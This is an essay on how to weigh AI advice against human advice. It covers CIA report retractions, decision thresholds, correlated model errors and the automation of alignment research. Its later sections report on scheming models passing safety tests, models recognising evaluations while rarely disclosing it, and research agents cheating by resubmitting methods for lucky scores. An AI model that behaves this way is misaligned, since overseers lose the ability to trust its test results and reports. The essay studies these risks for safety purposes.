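Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the CIA's retraction of three reports and said that reports of this kind "contain no intelligence" (Lyngaas, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, 2026). Mark Warner, the committee's Democratic vice chair, objected that political appointees had judged work that professionals should judge (Senator Warner's office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Brian O'Neill, a retired senior CIA officer, read the three reports and found clear judgments, cited evidence and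 no advocacy of particular policies. He warns that analysts will learn from retractions like these which conclusions will get them punished (The Contrarian, *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*).

Part of this dispute seems to be about relevance, which depends on the client. A report that met one administration's needs in 2021 may look like a waste of time to the next. That could be a reason to stop commissioning such reports, but it doesn't show that the earlier ones were biased.

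Checking what happened afterward doesn't settle the dispute either. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) argues that later events support the report on extremism. The report described women as increasingly important in recruitment and propaganda, and in 2025 a US court sentenced Dallas Humber, a propagandist for a white supremacist terrorist group, to 30 years in prison. This case supports the report's judgment, but analysts can reach a correct conclusion for biased reasons.

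The CIA did not specify in its announcement which standard each report had broken. If the board published its scores for all the reports it reviewed, outsiders could see whether reports with similar faults but more welcome conclusions had also failed.

The ombuds, who is supposed to protect analysts from political pressure, is not fully independent, because under Directive 203 the ombuds reports to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration. Curlee and Feinberg report that Bill Pulte, as acting director of national intelligence in 2026, fired the head of the mission integration office. They also report that Pulte's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council after the chair refused to rethink an assessment that undercut the administration's case about a Venezuelan gang. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports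 that Jay Clayton, who now leads ODNI, has begun undoing the work of both predecessors.

### AI reports and AI reviewers at the CIA

In April 2026, Ellis said the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no person was involved in writing it. The article does not give the report's subject or explain how the agency checked it.

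Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments and compare drafts against the tradecraft standards, with people still involved (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*). The agency plans to build these tools into all of its analytic platforms within two years. Ratcliffe has defended moving quickly by arguing that no approach to new technology is free of risk (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

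An AI reviewer could help find missing source descriptions, vague probabilities and unexplained changes from earlier reports. It could also apply the same scoring guide to thousands of drafts. But if similar models write and review the drafts, they may learn to satisfy the guide without improving the analysis. Whoever writes the reviewer's instructions would also decide how to interpret the disputed standards. A small change to the definition of "advocacy" could affect every draft in the agency, and analysts might never see it.

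In June 2026, an essay in the CIA's journal warned that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative, especially when time is short. It said AI could also push analysts towards mainstream interpretations and deprive junior staff of discussions with mentors. The essay recommended labelling AI contributions, describing the prompts, using several models and auditing cases where AI contributed to a mistake. A later article in the same journal, Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo*, argues that platforms that reward speed can weaken analysts' judgment without causing errors that anyone notices right away.

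### Applying the lessons to AI advice

A client should score reasoning and accuracy separately. Reviewers can score an AI memo's reasoning this week, while its forecasts may take a year to resolve. A combined score would hide repeated forecasting errors by an adviser whose memos are well argued.

At least three people should score the reasoning independently. This need not take long. The Melbourne raters scored about 16 short reports a day, or roughly one every half hour, though they didn't check any sources. Three full audits of the strategy memo in the earlier example would take 18 hours, longer than the ten hours a person needs to write it. A client could get three quick ratings for every memo and reserve repeated audits for a sample or for the most important decisions.

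The AI should give a probability for every forecast, with a date and a definition of the event. The client should record all the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, including those in memos that nobody used. It should also record how many judgments it could not score. Otherwise, a supplier could advertise an excellent score that covers only the easiest or clearest forecasts.

The office whose policy is at stake should not choose the reviewers or edit their scores, so that reviewers are protected from political pressure. If the reviewer is an AI system, someone outside that office should keep every version of its instructions. After each change, that person can have the system review old reports again and see which ones now fail.

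Some of what agencies have learned won't carry over to AI work. Writing a strategy memo requires judging whether a policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Directive 203 has no standard for that judgment, because intelligence analysts describe the world and are not supposed to recommend policies.

AI systems may also make different mistakes from human analysts. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the Canadian analysts were cautious because they had to defend their work to managers and other sceptical readers. An AI system that has learned to win approval could be overconfident instead, and making its forecasts more extreme would make them worse. Disagreement may become less common if agencies rely on the same model. The NSA's doubts about the 2016 judgment were a useful warning, but if every agency had used the same model, they might all have had the same unjustified confidence.

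In other ways, AI is easier to test than people. Testers can ask a model the same question repeatedly, as in the nuclear policy tests, but this works poorly with analysts because they remember their first answer. A model can also make 1,514 forecasts in much less time than the Canadian analysts needed, though the outcomes take just as long to become known. By then, the supplier will probably have replaced the model, so the client should have each new version answer the questions that are still open.

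## Whether AI advice should meet a stricter standard than human advice

Suppose a minister has a human adviser and an AI adviser. Both have been right on 90% of comparable questions, the evidence for the two records is equally good, and the minister can't check what either recommends today. Should the minister demand more of the AI before acting on its advice?

A stricter standard for AI advice could mean a higher accuracy threshold. For example, a decision-maker might follow human advice that is 90% likely to be right, but AI advice only if it is 95% likely to be right. A stricter standard could also mean keeping the threshold at 90% for both and asking for more evidence that the AI meets it.

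The threshold normally depends on the decision. If good advice gains the client *G*, bad advice loses *L*, and the advice is right with probability *p*, following it is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. This means that *p* must be greater than

*L* / (*L* + *G*).

If following a piece of advice gains $10 million when the advice is right and loses $90 million when it is wrong, it is worth following only if it is more than 90% likely to be right, whoever gave it. A stricter accuracy threshold for AI therefore makes sense only if its mistakes do more harm than the same mistakes by a person.

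### Reasons to be stricter with AI

AI mistakes can do more harm than human mistakes because many clients may use the same model. Suppose 100 agencies face the same question and each has an adviser who is wrong 10% of the time. On average, ten agencies will go wrong, whether or not the advisers make mistakes independently. But the chance that all 100 go wrong is one in 10^100 if the mistakes are independent, and 10% if every agency gets the same answer from one shared model.

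At the same error rate, a shared model does more harm than independent advisers only if mistakes are worse when they happen together. Suppose 100 agencies each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, each mistake costs $10 million, and 30 or more at once cause another $2 billion of damage because the other agencies can't cover for them. With independent advisers, the chance of that many mistakes is only about one in 40 million, so the expected cost is about $100 million. A shared model has a 10% chance of causing all 100 mistakes at once, which would cost $3 billion, so its expected cost is $300 million. Its error rate would have to fall to about 3.3% to match the independent advisers' expected cost.

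A government choosing a model for all 100 agencies therefore has good reason to set a stricter accuracy threshold. An agency choosing for itself may not notice the problem, because it faces a 10% chance of losing $10 million either way.

Human advisers aren't fully independent, since they read the same reports and learn from the same teachers. When agencies share an AI model, one correction can reach all of them, but deliberate interference is also easier. Someone who wanted to mislead every agency would only have to tamper with that model, instead of influencing 100 human advisers.

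Human experts can also be held legally and ethically accountable in a way that algorithms can't (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*). A careless adviser may lose a job or a lawsuit. If fear of this makes people more careful, their track records should already reflect it, so it isn't a reason to hold an AI with an equally good record to a stricter standard. The chance of compensation after a mistake does matter, but a contract with the AI's supplier could provide that too.

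AI advisers also have short track records, because developers replace models before many strategic questions resolve. And a model that is right on ordinary questions could still have a hidden aim that affects its advice on an important one. These are reasons to doubt that the evidence for the AI and the human adviser is equal, so they support asking for more evidence about the AI, not setting a higher accuracy threshold for it.

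### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, and discusses five kinds of evidence. The table gives a rough judgment of how useful each is for the minister.

| Evidence | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, including replies to the other expert | Some guide to knowledge, though a skilled debater can mislead | A weaker guide, since AI can reply fluently to almost anything |
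| Agreement from other experts | Useful if they reached their views separately | Less useful if other models make the same mistakes |
| Credentials and ratings | Degrees, previous jobs and references | Test scores, mostly on questions with known answers |
| Interests and biases | Employer, funding and career | The developer's interests and the effects of training |
| Track record | Often long, but rarely scored | Quick to build on short-range questions, but each new version needs its own |

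Information about an adviser's interests is often fairly easy to get. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap could arise because companies fund research on more promising drugs. Still, a minister asking an AI system about AI regulation should find out what its developer stands to gain.

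Agreement between experts can be much weaker evidence than it seems. If a guru's thousands of followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and two advisers are each right 80% of the time. If the first says yes, the chance that yes is correct is 80%. If the second independently agrees, the chance rises to 94%. But if the second always copies the first, it stays at 80%.

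### How often different models make the same mistake

AI models make the same mistakes much more often than independent advisers would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. But the mistakes of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies.

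The same researchers simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Any sensible firm would reject some of these applicants, but an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to succeed elsewhere if other models share its mistake.

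Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right about 92% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

On these figures, a second opinion may add little. A single model with this accuracy is wrong 8% of the time. If a second model with independent errors agrees with it, the chance that both are wrong falls below 1%. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the chance falls only to about 5%.

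Adding a different kind of model can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, the panel contained about twice as much independent information as the six alone. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

Correlations between pairs of models also don't show how often all of them fail together. If three advisers are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are independent, all three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 families on 330 maths problems and found that all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 failures,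 and mistakes in the answer key could have made every model look wrong on some of them. But a government that wants to know the risk to all 100 agencies should measure joint failures directly.

The evidence that AI models' forecasting errors are more alike than people's is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. But it measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome of a question is the same for every model, which raises the correlation even if the forecasts themselves are unrelated. For example, two forecasters whose answers vary independently between 45% and 55% would have almost perfectly correlated errors.

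Spiro also found that the models' biases across five subjects resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. If the models learned these biases from people, a human second opinion may not be fully independent either. Five subjects are too few to be confident about this.

Some models seem to make different mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 within a group of less accurate models. How much models' errors overlap evidently depends on the task and the models, so a client should test possible advisers on questions like the ones it plans to ask.

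Agreement between models may be even weaker evidence on matters of judgment. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models agreed with one another several times more than with people about which sentences in a text mattered.

### Whether AI needs to explain itself better than people do

Some people want a stricter standard for AI advice because they can't see how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that human decisions are also opaque. People can give reasons, but they are often mistaken about what influenced them and invent explanations afterwards. A loan officer, for example, may mostly be reacting to how much they like the applicant. Human biases can also be hard to correct, since evidence against a racial stereotype often fails to change a prejudiced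 person's mind.

Zerilli and colleagues think AI should explain its decisions as people do, in terms of beliefs and goals, rather than give a technical account of its inner workings. They warn that a stricter rule could keep useful tools out of the areas that most need them. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee called for a stricter standard than human decision-makers have to meet. It said that no AI system should make decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain them, even if this delayed the system's use.

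Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610. In human terms, the plane's control system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This explanation leaves out the design flaw, the system's heavy reliance on one sensor. They also argue that some systems have no reasons that people can understand. An image classifier, for example, might rely on a complicated combination of pixel values that doesn't correspond to any human concept.

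Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change an algorithm more easily than a brain, which makes them more responsible for what it does. This is a good argument for asking an AI supplier how it trained the model, what hidden instructions the model receives and how the model performed in tests. But both papers are about transparency, and a minister could accept much of each while still requiring the same accuracy from human and AI advisers.

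Part of the demand for explanations may come from an illusion. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

A stricter accuracy threshold for AI can also lead to worse decisions, because a minister who rejects AI advice has to rely on something else. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80%. A minister who requires 95% from the AI but only 80% from the human will follow the human and be wrong twice as often as if they had followed the AI. The earlier memo example had a similar problem because it counted only the AI's errors.

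### Discounting and over-trusting AI advice

People sometimes trust AI advice too little or too much. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 2015 paper that found people less forgiving of AI errors than of human ones, and a 2019 paper that found people preferred AI advice. A later analysis of 163 studies tried to reconcile the two. It found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the decision doesn't call for personal treatment.

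In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, investment experts believed that AI could use explicit knowledge effectively but were less confident about its use of tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. Officials might have the same doubts about strategic advice that depends on an AI's understanding of a foreign leader.

Berger and colleagues measured how these attitudes affect accuracy by analysing more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

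This was too cautious, because the AI was usually right when they disagreed. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong, while in 13 the person was right and the AI was wrong. People ended up with the correct answer in roughly 17 or 18 of these 34 disagreements, but would have got 21 right by always siding with the AI.

Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues made the opposite mistake and trusted the AI too much. This may be partly because the advice took a different form. The AI gave only an answer or a probability in the main datasets that Berger and colleagues used, but in most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues it argued its case in conversation, which was much more persuasive than a bare answer. Strategy memos also present arguments, so their readers may be more at risk of trusting AI too much than too little.

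Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the client accepts their answer. Otherwise, a second person decides without AI advice. In their calculations, this method gave the right answer about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who had seen the AI's advice did. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

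This method keeps the human judgments independent, but it depends on people being reasonably good at the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all of them on detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. If officials do little better than chance on a strategic question, asking a second official won't help much.

### One loss threshold for both advisers

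A minister could use the same rule for weighing gains and losses with an AI adviser and a human one, but ask for different evidence from each. Suppose both have been right on 96% of ordinary questions, but the AI has a 2% chance of a hidden fault that makes it wrong on the question at hand, and the human has a 0.5% chance of a similar problem, such as a secret conflict of interest. The chance that the advice is right is then 0.98 × 96%, or 94.1%, for the AI and 0.995 × 96%, or 95.5%, for the human.

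The table applies this to two invented decisions. The government can end the reporting trial at any time, but it can't recall a biology model after publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run it.

| Decision | Gain if the advice is right | Loss if it is wrong | Threshold | Human (95.5%) | AI (94.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a six-month trial of AI incident reporting | $10 million | $5 million | 33% | Follow | Follow |
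| Publish the weights of a powerful biology model | $100 million | $1.9 billion | 95% | Follow | Ask for more evidence |

For the trial, both advisers are so far above the threshold that investigating the AI further would not be worth the time. For the biology model, the AI narrowly fails the test that the human passes. The AI's supplier could fix this with evidence that a hidden fault is less likely. Outsiders could inspect the AI's training and instructions, and testers could ask it the question many times while changing who would benefit from the answer. If this evidence reduced the estimated chance of a fault to 0.5%, the minister should treat the two advisers the same.

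The same rule can account for shared errors. If 100 agencies would act on one model's answer, the government should add to *L* the extra damage from simultaneous mistakes, and this raises the threshold.

In practice, nobody can estimate the chance of a hidden fault this precisely, and the human adviser probably shouldn't pass either. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 60 correct answers in a row to show that an adviser's error rate is below 5%. Few human advisers have a scored record on even ten comparable decisions. The minister would do better to keep the weights private for now, since the government can still publish them later.

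But waiting is sometimes the riskier choice. Suppose an AI system warns that a volcano is about to erupt and recommends evacuating a town. Evacuation costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the volcano erupts. Following a correct warning therefore saves $980 million and following a false one loses $20 million, so the threshold for acting is only 2%. The minister should order the evacuation even if such warnings are right only one time in ten. If the minister insisted on 95% because the warning came from an AI, many people could die.

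## Deciding where to trust AI labour, with alignment research as the comparison

Some alignment research tasks are about as easy to check as a software patch, while others may be as hard to check as a strategy memo. AI already does much of this research. According to *Alignment is not solved*, by the end of 2025 Anthropic's Claude was writing almost all research code, running standard experiments and doing most of the transcript reading. It had also passed the alignment team's interview on coming up with research ideas.

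### Three kinds of alignment research

Some alignment research consists of experiments with measurable results. A researcher might change how a model learns and count how often it then agrees with a user's false statement. Other work is formal, such as a proof that a defence will detect a certain kind of hidden trigger in a model. Conceptual work has neither measurable results nor proofs to check. It includes describing how an AI system could become dangerous, judging whether an honesty test measures honesty, and combining many results into an estimate of risk.

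A single project can include all three. Software can check the proof about hidden triggers, but someone still has to judge whether the proof's definition of a trigger covers the dangerous ones.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that AI can take over experimental and formal work first and then help with conceptual work. Scientists have a good record of judging research when they can run experiments or check the mathematics, but people often go on disagreeing when they can only think and argue, as in philosophy and some political debates. Research counts as conceptual in this sense if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions.

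The immediate goal is AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is easier than building a safe superintelligence. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that reaching it will mainly take more of the experimental work people already do. Large numbers of AI researchers could then run experiments on how to check conceptual work. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people catch the ones they had missed. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

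Other experiments would test the AI instead of its output. If a model trained on easy physics problems also does well on harder ones that people can still grade, that is some evidence that it may do well on problems too hard for people to grade.

These methods may not be enough. Carlsmith admits that a large team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't judge new string theory, even with AI help. A scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could also behave well in every experiment researchers use to predict its behaviour. Researchers would then need strong checks on the research itself, which Carlsmith expects to be available mainly for experimental and formal work.

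### A test on ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI can do the experimental part of alignment research on ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and saw the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks.

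The scoring made it hard to succeed by exploiting one benchmark. On each benchmark, a method scored the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is

(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃)^(1/3).

A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 40%. The evaluators also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

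On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top-scoring methods improved on the original model for all ten failures. Methods chosen for further testing also did better in almost all conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour, and they still worked on larger models. When agents had only one benchmark to aim for, their gains did not carry over.

The best AI methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people made proposals, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly cases where an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score. The monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so they may have missed some kinds of cheating.

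In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence because Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 attempts.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can fix failures that people already know how to measure. They do not show whether the benchmarks cover the most important failures, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

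### How honest research could produce a false safety assessment

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think that this remaining work could go badly wrong even without sabotage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe to use. The plan produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the chance that the next model is not scheming. Their argument runs as follows:

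1. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply. These judgments have no clear criteria, and people make systematic mistakes in them.
2. Researchers also have to combine many studies that may share the same errors. If they misjudge how much the studies have in common, the assessment can be wrong even if no single study is.
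3. AI will make mistakes in both kinds of judgment, and people will probably find them harder to spot than human mistakes.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, an overconfident assessment could lead people to use a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.
5. AI therefore has to make these judgments well the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train it to do so.

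Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the third step. Training on human approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss. Some AI mistakes are unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training tend to make the same errors. Agents also produce more research than people can review carefully, and they may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

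AI reviewers could help with the volume, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *MLReplicate* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.29) between automated and human ratings of AI-written papers, and concluded that automated review may suit coarse filtering.

The fifth step depends on problems with the two main training proposals. One is to train AI on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. A model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but if those tests don't measure honesty, it may not learn to design one that does. The other is to break a hard judgment into easier ones. People would still have to judge how relevant each experiment is and combine judgments whose errors are related.

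### What shared errors do to the evidence

A shared error can have a very large effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and researchers give it ten tests. A safe model always passes, while a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the results are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a scheming model would recognise all ten tests and behave well throughout. Ten passes then leave a 9% chance that the model is scheming. A hundred more tests of the same kind would hardly change that 9%. Evidence that reduced the chance of a scheming model recognising the tests and behaving well from 10% to 2% would lower the chance that the model is scheming to about 2%.

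Models have become better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that it had recognised a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, although the model may still be behaving as it normally would. When the model doesn't disclose that it has recognised the test, it is harder for researchers to know which results to discount.

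The same doubt applies to tests for sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models. This is reassuring about those models, but less so if they knew researchers were watching.

### Replies to the argument

Some people expect decision-makers to know that AI research is unreliable and give it less weight. Much good research would then go unused, but few people would be falsely confident. Discounting prevents false confidence only if it applies to the evidence as a whole, rather than to each result separately. Suppose cautious reviewers assume that a scheming model passes each test 75% of the time instead of 50%. They would put the chance of scheming at 5% after ten passes and below one in a million after fifty, when the true chance is still 9%.

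Another reply is that people will keep reviewing the most important results for some time, and can correct an AI system when they see it repeat a mistake. This should remove many errors, but not the ones that reviewers consistently miss.

A stronger reply is that human researchers also make these errors, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without supporting evidence, in the ether, a medium supposed to carry light. Leaving alignment research to people could also be dangerous, because they may be too slow if AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI. If neither people nor AI can produce a reliable assessment in time, the safest choice is to delay the new model. Carlsmith also thinks extra time would be extremely valuable, even if AI does most of the research.

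### Alignment tasks and their counterparts

Most alignment tasks have a close counterpart in another field.

| Alignment task | Similar task elsewhere | What success leaves open in both |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce a measured failure | Patch a vulnerability | Behaviour outside the tests |
| Prove that a defence works | Prove that a program meets its specification | Whether the definitions say what people meant |
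| Predict the result of an experiment | Make a short-range forecast | Skill on other kinds of question |
| Judge whether a test measures honesty | Judge whether an indicator measures a policy's success | Whether the measure holds up once someone tries to score well on it |
| Assess whether a new model is safe to use | Advise a government on strategy | Whether the overall judgment is right |

The tasks at the top of this table belong near the top of the first section's ranking, and those at the bottom belong near its end. A patch is much easier to check than conceptual alignment work, which Carlsmith thinks is unusually hard to check compared with forecasting and cybersecurity in general.

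Strategic advice may be no easier to check than alignment research. A safety assessment has a right answer even if nobody can find it, because a model either is or isn't scheming, whereas two ministers may disagree about what would make a policy good. But a government can often try a policy and then change it, while people who rely on a dangerous model may be unable to correct the mistake.

Feedback can make up for unclear criteria. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of a document on company culture, which is hard to judge by itself but may eventually affect profits. Similarly, an idea for making AI more capable can eventually be judged by whether it improves benchmark results. Much of the disagreement over automating alignment research is about whether it has equally safe and direct feedback.

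### Three levels of trust

A client can assign each task one of three levels of trust: act on the output, act on it after a named check, or use it only as one input to the decision. The level depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Checkability:** Can someone find most of the serious errors before the client acts?
2. **Stakes:** How much could an undetected error cost, and how much could waiting cost?
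3. **Reversibility:** Can the client undo the action before most of the harm occurs?
4. **Learning:** Will errors become obvious soon enough to improve the next decision?

If errors would do little harm, could be reversed and would soon be obvious, the client can act on the output without checking it each time. Otherwise, the client should look for a check that makes the output likely enough to be right to meet the threshold *L* / (*L* + *G*) from the previous section, and write down what the check is and who will do it. The delegation rule shows whether the check is worth doing. If no check is good enough, the client should treat the output as only one input and needs other grounds for the decision, such as independent evidence or a judgment someone made before reading the AI's.

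The same questions apply to human work, consistent with the earlier argument for using one loss threshold for human and AI advisers. The table applies these questions to five tasks.

| Task | Checkable before acting? | Cost of an error | Reversible? | Chance to learn | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast next month's incident reports to plan staffing | Hardly | Some overtime | Yes | Every month | Act on the output |
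| Patch a flaw in software that hospitals use | Mostly | Disruption or an attack | Usually | Often within weeks | Act after tests of the trigger and its variants, functional tests and a maintainer's review |
| Turn an agreed reporting policy into legal text | Mostly | Legal disputes and loopholes | Slowly, by amendment | Over years | Act after a consistency check, a lawyer's search for conflicts and test cases written in advance |
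| Advise on suspending an export rule | Only in part | Billions of dollars | Only in part | Rarely | Use as one input |
| Assess whether a powerful new model is safe to release | Only in part | Possibly a catastrophe | Perhaps not | Perhaps too late | Use as one input |

The staffing forecast gets the most trust, even though nobody can check it in advance, because a bad forecast does little harm and the office finds out within a month.

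Making an action more reversible can partly replace checking. Suppose 7% of the patches that pass every test have a fault that would cost hospitals $5 million in total. The expected loss is $350,000 per patch. If 1% of hospitals install each patch a week early, and this exposes 80% of such faults at a cost of $50,000 each, the expected loss falls to about $73,000. But the other hospitals stay vulnerable for another week, so this is a bad idea if attackers are already using the flaw that the patch fixes.

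The safety assessment shows why a long list of passed tests may not be enough. Suppose releasing a model gains $10 billion if it is safe and causes $1 trillion of harm if it is scheming. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance that the model is safe is above about 99%. Someone who treats the ten tests in the earlier example as independent would put that chance at 99.9% and release the model. Allowing for a 10% chance that a scheming model would recognise the tests lowers the figure to 91%, which is far too low.

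Parts of a task can deserve more trust than the whole. A client who uses the export memo as only one input can still rely on a quotation in it after checking it against the source. Someone judging the new model can rely on a benchmark score after an independent team has repeated the test.

Treating AI advice as "one input" should not become an excuse for doing nothing. When waiting is more dangerous than acting, as with the volcano warning, even doubtful advice can be reason enough to act.

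### Whether AI should work mainly on checkable tasks

Directing AI labour to tasks people can check would reduce hidden errors, but checkability alone is not enough to decide where governments and charities should spend money on AI work.

Companies may do much of the checkable work anyway because it is profitable. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), therefore advises against projects that industry already has strong reasons to pursue, such as making AI agents better in general. Suppose a checkable project produces $5 of benefit per dollar, but 90% of that benefit would have happened without the funder. The funder then adds 50 cents of benefit per dollar. If a less checkable project has a 50% chance of producing $2 per dollar, and 30% of that would have happened anyway, the funder adds 70 cents per dollar on average.

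The comparison changes if bad work does harm instead of just wasting money. If each dollar spent on a failure caused 60 cents of harm, the less checkable project would add only 49 cents. The case for funding it therefore depends on keeping its mistakes from influencing important decisions, which is a good reason to treat its output as only one input to those decisions.

Profit doesn't pay for all checkable work either. The maintainers of curl are overloaded even though a great many companies use their software.

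A more serious objection is that the most important questions may be among the hardest to check. Finnveden points out that it is easier to tell whether someone has built a powerful technology than whether they have correctly predicted that releasing it will cause an irreversible catastrophe. If AI labour goes only to checkable tasks, people's ability to build dangerous technologies may improve faster than their ability to decide whether to use them.

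Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a 2026 article about AI tools that help people find out what is true, gives two examples of mistakes people might make about digital minds. They might hand over the future to AI systems that are not conscious, or fail to treat conscious ones with dignity, and no known test would reveal either mistake. Forethought expects forecasting tools to improve without much of this problem, because their predictions can be checked against events. It worries most about conceptual research, where people find it hard to tell a clarifying idea from one that is merely satisfying.

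Researchers can also work on making important questions easier to check. To improve forecasts more than a year ahead, Finnveden suggests experimenting with forecasts of one to 12 months. Researchers would have AI systems use different kinds of argument, wait for the events, and see which kinds led to accurate answers. They should look for lessons that people can understand, such as a finding that arguments from analogy usually work badly. A 100,000-word prompt that improves the scores for unknown reasons would be a poor guide to forecasts that nobody can score in time.

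Another group would try to make the AI's advice subtly misleading and see whether readers noticed. If the advice often fooled readers on questions about the next few months, they should assume that a scheming model could also fool them about the next few decades.

Finnveden also suggests training a capable model without any data from the last three years, or even the last 30. The model could then make long-range forecasts whose outcomes people already know. The leaks that spoil ordinary backtests would be a problem here too, and a developer would have to plan for this before an expensive training run began.

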